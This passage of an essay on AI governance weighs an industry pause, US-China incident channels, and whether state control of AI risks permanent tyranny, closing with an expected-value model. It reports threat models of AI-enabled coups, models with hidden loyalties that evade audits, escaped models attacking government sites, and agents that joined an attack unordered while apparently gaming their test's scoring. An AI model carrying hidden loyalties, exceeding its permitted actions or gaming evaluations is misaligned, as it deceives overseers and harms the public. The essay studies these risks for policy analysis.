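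Congress wouldn't have to suspend antitrust law to allow a pause. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and gives them a defence in antitrust cases if they stay within its terms. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that suppliers could coordinate deliveries of masks and other medical equipment. No one has tested whether it could cover a pause in AI training, and it might not, because Congress wrote the law to increase the supply of things the country needs. Even so, using the act for a pause would be better than using it to force Anthropic to supply Claude.

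The companies could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue. A favourable answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and an administration can use antitrust law against companies whose plans it opposes. In 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than President Trump wanted. It dropped the inquiry a few months later. AI companies that slowed down against a president's wishes would have reason to fear a similar investigation.

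### How far Washington and Beijing have got

A pause by every American company would still leave out Chinese companies. Scientists from both countries have met privately since 2023 and agreed on some dangers that AI developers should avoid. These meetings can help prepare for agreements between governments, but scientists can't make promises on behalf of armies or state-backed companies.

The United States and China have moved slowly. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was about to meet China's vice premier He Lifeng, said there was an opening for talks on AI safety. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

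In the summer of 2026, AI companies' experiments led to attacks on government websites in two countries. If an escaped American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have to work out whether the attack was accidental or ordered. The channel between the two governments would let Washington give a quick and credible explanation, which no company could do in its place and which could prevent retaliation. The US government would first need to know what had happened inside the company, so incident reporting at home matters for diplomacy too.

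But a channel for incidents doesn't slow anyone down. Asked about working with China, Trump said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Rugaber and colleagues also report his view that the race will have a winner and a loser. In Carlsmith's example, he seems to think the United States does better by rushing even if China holds back, and inspections can't change that preference. So the president's own policy was partly the obstacle to a deal in late 2026. A country can lose the benefits of state action even while its government is heavily involved in other areas.

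### The case for leaving it to the companies

The White House thinks this is roughly how things should be. An official told Curi that the companies know the most about AI and "are not 12-year-olds". If they think the situation is so dire, the official said, they have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". The vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

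The official is right that companies can slow down, as OpenAI showed. But the official also complained that the companies needed to reach a consensus and hadn't "agreed on anything", which is fair only if the government makes it legal for them to agree. The government could offer them a supervised agreement at little cost and without a new regulator. So far, the administration has asked competitors to agree on a common position, while one of its former advisers calls their attempt a cartel.

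Those who know most about a danger don't necessarily have the best reasons to avoid it. Tobacco companies understood the dangers of cigarettes and kept selling them. A more useful argument for governments staying out is that outsiders who know less will write bad rules, and that Congress rarely repeals a bad rule once agencies and companies have organised themselves around it. On this view, going without a law for a few years is better than having the wrong one for decades. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave this argument some support when he said that new technology had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete. If Congress had turned those recommendations into detailed requirements, developers might now be complying with outdated rules.

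A bad law costs more if it is hard to repeal, but it may still be worth having. Suppose a mediocre AI law would cost the country $5 billion a year and survive for 20 years, for a total of $100 billion. If the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $10 trillion, the law pays for itself by making that disaster one percentage point less likely over the whole period. If the worst plausible disaster would cost $500 billion, the law has to reduce the risk by 20 points, and doing without it is probably better. People who expect AI accidents to stay small can therefore reasonably prefer to wait. People who think an accident could kill millions can't justify waiting solely on the grounds that Congress is bad at repealing laws.

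Governments that pass no AI law now may also end up passing a worse one later. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with little time to study it, and kept renewing some of its temporary surveillance powers until 2020. After a serious AI disaster, legislators would face similar pressure to give officials broad powers quickly, and the people who now prefer no law to a bad one would have much less influence over the law's contents.

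## Whether concentrated power is a worse danger than uncontrolled AI

Congress could let some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers lapse because officials who wanted to keep them had to win a vote. Some researchers fear that a government with very capable AI could escape that kind of correction. A state strong enough to keep AI under control might then be impossible to remove, so the worst result of relying on it would be permanent tyranny.

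### Soldiers who might refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some of the troops moved slowly, and one commander later testified that he hadn't carried out an order to drag the legislators out. Enough legislators reached the chamber to vote down martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it.

Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers to threaten people and officials to keep the country running, and enough of them have to cooperate. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do those jobs, a handful of people might be able to seize power without the soldiers and officials. *Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar wrote for the careers organisation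 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

The simplest version involves no secrecy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a head of state who has the government's AI systems trained to obey the leader personally instead of the law. Nothing dramatic happens at first. Later the leader cancels an election, and the AI systems that make up much of the government's workforce go along with it because of how they were trained.

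A faction already in office is the most likely to try to use AI to concentrate power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that democracies now erode more often through elected leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. It also points out that a ruler who relies on AI gains capacity but becomes dependent on whoever supplies and runs the systems.

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was partly about that dependence. Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans resembled what the South Korean commander said he had done. But nobody elected Anthropic, and another supplier might use the same veto for worse reasons. Hadshar prefers a proposal for "law-following AI", which would refuse illegal orders no matter who gave them. Such an AI seems compatible with the department's demand for "all lawful uses".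 It wouldn't have satisfied Anthropic, which complained that the law hadn't caught up with what AI could do, and it wouldn't stop a faction that can rewrite the law.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, seeming to work normally for everyone while secretly favouring one person. An executive at a company that supplies the army might arrange this, and the models could pass the loyalty on to later models they help train. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small models a hidden loyalty to one politician and found that outside audits mostly missed it, while checks of the training data caught it. Inspecting only the finished model may therefore not be enough.

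Hadshar's interviewer objected that armies are slow to buy new technology, which should leave time to notice a problem. Hadshar answered that slow buying made her more worried. An army that adopts AI slowly for years and then rushes, perhaps because a rival has pulled ahead, won't have learned how to vet it. A plotter also wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by convincing everyone else that they had already won.

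A better reason for doubt is that today's AI systems are too unreliable to use in a coup. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had ordered it. A dictator who replaced the army with systems like these could lose control of the country to them. So progress on controlling AI, which everyone worried about extinction wants, would also remove an obstacle for tyrants. And a faction that tried to seize power with AI before then could cause humans to lose control of it.

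### Citizens a government could do without

Even a brutal government usually needs its people to work, and workers can strike. Hadshar thinks this gives ordinary people leverage, because a government can lock them up but can't take away their labour. If AI did nearly all valuable work, strikes would achieve nothing. Governments would also get their revenue from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, so they would have weaker selfish reasons to keep citizens healthy, educated and content.

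She compares this with countries that depend on oil, which are often undemocratic. Norway is the obvious exception, and she mentions two possible explanations: it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and oil provides a smaller share of its government's revenue. She puts that share at roughly 30%, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea.

Evidence from a few countries can't show which explanation is right, because Norway had both strong institutions and a smaller share of revenue from oil. If its institutions protected it, other established democracies have reason for hope. They have much less if the smaller share did, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. Norway also saves much of its oil income in a national fund and spends only a small part each year, so its government still relies on taxpayers. Other countries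 could treat AI income the same way, but only while people still earn wages to tax.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, found it hard to believe that people would let anyone take away rights they had fought for, since retired and unemployed people still vote. Hadshar agreed that countries like the United States probably wouldn't abolish the vote. She imagines elections that continue but decide very little. Parties would use AI from big technology companies to help choose their candidates, who would compete to offer the most generous state payments. A small group would decide foreign policy and investment, and would influence what people believed through the AI systems they used to follow the news.

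This scenario would be harder to resist than a military coup because no single day's events would call for resistance. But it depends on AI replacing almost all human work. If half the population still had jobs that mattered, citizens would have much more leverage than in the democracy Hadshar describes.

Past tyrannies ended because other countries conquered or outperformed them, or because the dictator died and the successors quarrelled. AI could make each of these less likely. A single world power would have no rival to lose to, and its AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler's death. Hadshar also suggests that several powers might divide the world between them and have AI enforce the agreement permanently, though she isn't sure this is technically possible.

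In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, RussellThor described the view that the Soviet Union would have survived with the computers of 2020. Wei Dai replied that this seemed like pure speculation, since even China runs a market economy and nobody seems to be planning a whole economy with modern computers. That is a fair answer about economic failure but a weaker one about revolt. The Soviet government fell partly because people could organise against it, and better surveillance might have stopped them.

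### Four jobs that carry different amounts of power

The danger of concentrated power should count more heavily against some kinds of state action on AI than others. Writing a safety rule gives officials very little they could use to stay in office permanently, whereas owning the only superintelligence might give them everything they need to do so.

| What the state does | What it gains | How it could abuse this |
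|---|---|---|
| Sets rules for AI companies | The power to fine and prosecute | It writes rules that favour its friends |
| Approves or stops new models | A veto over products | It uses the veto to punish a company |
| Enforces a ban on AI development | Knowledge of who has chips, and perhaps of what researchers are doing | It watches its opponents |
| Runs the only frontier project | The AI itself | It no longer needs anyone's consent |

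Carlsmith worries least about the first two rows. An agency that approves models doesn't have to own any, so several companies can keep competing under it. He accepts that the power to stop a new technology is worrying in itself, but governments already have it. The export order of June 2026 supports his view. It was a bad use of power, but Anthropic got its models back, and the commerce secretary gained no power over elections.

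Some bans on AI development would be much more intrusive to enforce than others. Inspectors can watch large data centres without watching many people, but a small team with modest equipment can develop better algorithms. Carlsmith thinks that outlawing this research would strongly deter it if a government made a serious effort to enforce the law. Governments already ban some research on chemical and biological weapons, though he grants that a ban on AI research may be harder to enforce. But to be highly confident that nobody was secretly breaking the ban, a state would need surveillance he calls "extremely scary", which is one of his reasons for doubting that a pause could last for decades. A shorter pause that relies on counting chips would intrude less on privacy but let some secret research continue.

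He worries most about a single project doing all the frontier development, or one country using overwhelming military power to stop everyone else, even if that country or coalition is democratic. In 2024 Dario Amodei proposed that democracies gain a military advantage through AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperate. Such a coalition could enforce safety rules on the whole world. But everyone else's safety would then depend on its members staying democratic, and recent American politics gives reason to doubt that they will.

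Within one country, one organisation can build AI models and another can approve them. This separation is much harder between rival countries, because each would expect a joint approval body to leak its secrets. The United States and China could remove this fear by sharing all their methods, but the leader would have to give up its lead, and the two countries would be much closer to running a single project. Alternatively, one country could approve its own models and impose limits on the other, but then the same country would be both builder and approver. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted checks or more neutral examiners might help, but does not claim to have solved the problem.

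A single project would also be unusually easy to capture. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government puts all American AI development under a nine-member council. The leading company gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Within a few years those advisers write most of the proposals and evaluate the options, always slightly in the company's favour. Its executives could seize control openly but don't need to. The scenario illustrates how capture by a company and concentration of state power could become the same problem, though it isn't evidence that this would happen.

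According to Qureshi's summary, Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer something like Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and other countries founded in 1964. An international body would set the terms and hire several competing developers, so that none would be irreplaceable, although the body would still need oversight. Carlsmith mentions splitting oversight between independent institutions, publishing what they do and giving their powers an end date. These are sensible precautions, but an end date only works if someone can still enforce it.

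### Ranking tyranny and extinction

People who agree about these risks can still disagree about which outcome is worse. Rudi C, one of Tabarrok's commenters, wrote that human extinction would be preferable to "a totalitarian stagnant state" and that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Another commenter replied that people who push for extinction have never been dead under it.

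Most people who live under dictators want to go on living, and their descendants may one day be free, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. The usual reply is that a tyranny backed by AI might never end and could be crueller than any in history. 80,000 Hours lists some reasons why it might be bearable, but doesn't find them compelling. For example, AI could make everyone rich, and rulers who can't lose power have less reason to torture dissidents. But nothing would stop such rulers from being cruel, and some of the worst rulers have been cruel out of spite or fanaticism.

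Losing control of AI needn't mean extinction. Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough note, compares rule by a human who has used AI to seize power with rule by the AI itself. He leans towards thinking the human would be worse. He argues that developers train AI systems to be honest and kind, while evolution often rewarded people for being selfish, and that the sort of person who would take over the world is likely to be more vengeful or sadistic than average.

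Davidson gives several serious arguments on the other side. An AI that takes over has already shown that its training failed. People also know roughly what other people want, while an AI's values might be very strange. He also expected future models to spend more of their training on automated tasks that reward success and less on learning to be decent. The attack on Hugging Face fits that worry better than his conclusion, since METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. I put little weight on his ranking, but his note does show that "uncontrolled AI" and "extinction" aren't the same thing.

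Carlsmith doesn't try to rank the two dangers. He doubts that ignoring the risk of permanent authoritarianism can be justified on either factual or ethical grounds, and thinks AI safety advocates have sometimes been too reluctant to admit a possible trade-off. For example, if democracies slow down and dictatorships don't, the dictatorships may have the strongest AI.

### Whether regulation makes tyranny more likely

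Richard Ngo thought regulation could cause a catastrophe in two ways, one of which was tyranny. Rudi C thought that if the government stopped everyone except a few powerful organisations from working on AI, those organisations would carry on in secret, as states did with nuclear weapons, and the result would almost surely be dictatorship.

Kokotajlo also feared a pause that spared the biggest companies, but he drew a different conclusion. He wrote that he supports some kinds of AI regulation partly because he thinks they reduce the risk of totalitarianism. His proposal that companies report their systems' abilities to the public is a good example, because a secret project is useful to a would-be dictator and dangerous to everyone else. Wei Dai also wanted a pause partly to reduce the risk of totalitarianism.

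Carlsmith sees some merit in this. A slower pace would give countries time to adapt their checks and balances, and a government that doesn't fear losing control of AI might still agree to slow down if it feared a rival's military dominance. But he warns against assuming that time always helps. Although a year's delay rarely leaves scientists knowing less about AI safety, it can give a faction time to become much stronger.

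Keeping the state out wouldn't prevent tyranny by a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could use advanced AI internally to develop spying and hacking abilities that match those of states, and they wouldn't face the elections and other checks that restrain a democratic government. A small group inside such a company could try to overthrow an elected government or gradually make it irrelevant. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since the company might never sell its most capable systems.

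Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that government oversight makes a takeover by a company less likely and abuse by the government more likely. Even an audit for hidden loyalties has this drawback. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its systems if a president used them to seize power, and an audit would find and remove it. I don't think this is a good reason to skip the audit, because a company planning its own coup would want the same hidden control, and outsiders couldn't tell which purpose it served.

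Hadshar said there was no robust answer to whether people should trust the government or companies if they had to choose. Some people would rather have Google as world dictator because they expect it to be more competent, and others would choose the US government because it has more checks on its power. She would rather avoid the choice by giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the best AI, so that the executive isn't the only part of the state that has it. This wouldn't require anyone to trust a new regulator, although it would need funding.

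### How likely capture would have to be

A rough calculation can put the two dangers together. Compare a world where the state governs AI with one where it stays out, and let:

- *c* be the chance that a company or faction captures the state's powers over AI
- *r* be how much a state that works properly lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe
- *h* be how much a captured state raises that chance
- *t* be how much a captured state raises the chance of lasting tyranny
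- *w* be how bad tyranny is compared with an AI catastrophe, so that 1 means equally bad and 2 means twice as bad

The state works properly with probability 1 − *c*, so its expected benefit is (1 − *c*) × *r*. Its expected harm is *c* × (*h* + *wt*). The benefit is larger when

*c* < *r* / (*r* + *h* + *wt*).

The right-hand side is the highest chance of capture anyone should accept before preferring to keep the state out. All the numbers below are invented.

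| *r* | *h* | *t* | *w* | Highest acceptable chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.22 |

In the top row, a working state lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. At a 50% chance of capture, the expected benefit of involving the state is five points and the expected harm is 3.5, so you could think capture more likely than not and still want the state involved. In the third row, the state's role is powerful enough for capture to add 15 points to the risk of tyranny. At the same chance of capture, the expected harm rises to 8.5 points, and the state should stay out.

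The bottom row is closer to the view of someone like Matthew Barnett, who thought the danger from AI was fairly small to begin with. On that view, even a 25% chance of capture would be too high.

The third row also shows why built-in limits are worth having even if they don't make capture less likely. Limits that cut *t* from 0.15 to 0.05 would raise the acceptable chance of capture from 37% to 59%.

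In the model, a captured state is no worse than no state involvement when *h* + *wt* is zero or less. Suppose a captured agency still stops a few reckless projects, lowering the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points (*h* = −0.02), but raises the risk of tyranny by one (*t* = 0.01). With *w* at 1, *h* + *wt* is −0.01, so even certain capture would leave people one point better off than no state involvement. If *h* + *wt* were exactly zero, certain capture would leave them no worse off, and any chance of avoiding capture would favour state involvement.

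In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful to the public but still better than no regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration is probably an example. Someone who wants to keep governments out of AI therefore has to show that a captured regulator would be worse than none.

The model leaves out a lot, including Kokotajlo's point that good regulation can make tyranny less likely. If a working state also lowered that risk by three points, the limit in the top row would rise from 59% to 65%. The model also does not distinguish between kinds of capture, although a company that captures a regulator may mostly increase *h*, by weakening safety rules, and a political faction may mostly increase *t*.

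The model also leaves out time. If capture has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one capture is about 40% after ten years and 64% after 20. A government that is safe enough to run a five-year pause may therefore not be safe enough to run a permanent one. But a regulator that works well for 15 years before anyone captures it has already done a lot of good, which the model also omits.

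The calculation also leaves out the benefits people lose when AI arrives later, and the chance that a coup attempt would let AI systems escape human control. Nobody has reliable estimates for any of the five numbers, and small changes in the guesses can reverse the answer.

Finally, the model compares state action with a world where the state stays out of AI, but that world may not be an option. A government that passes no AI safety law still has an army, an intelligence service and the money to buy AI for both. It could give them systems that obey only the president, even if it regulated no companies. So *t* should include only the risk of tyranny that safety powers would add. That added risk may be quite small if the state sets rules and approves models, but it could be most of the risk if the state runs the world's only frontier project.
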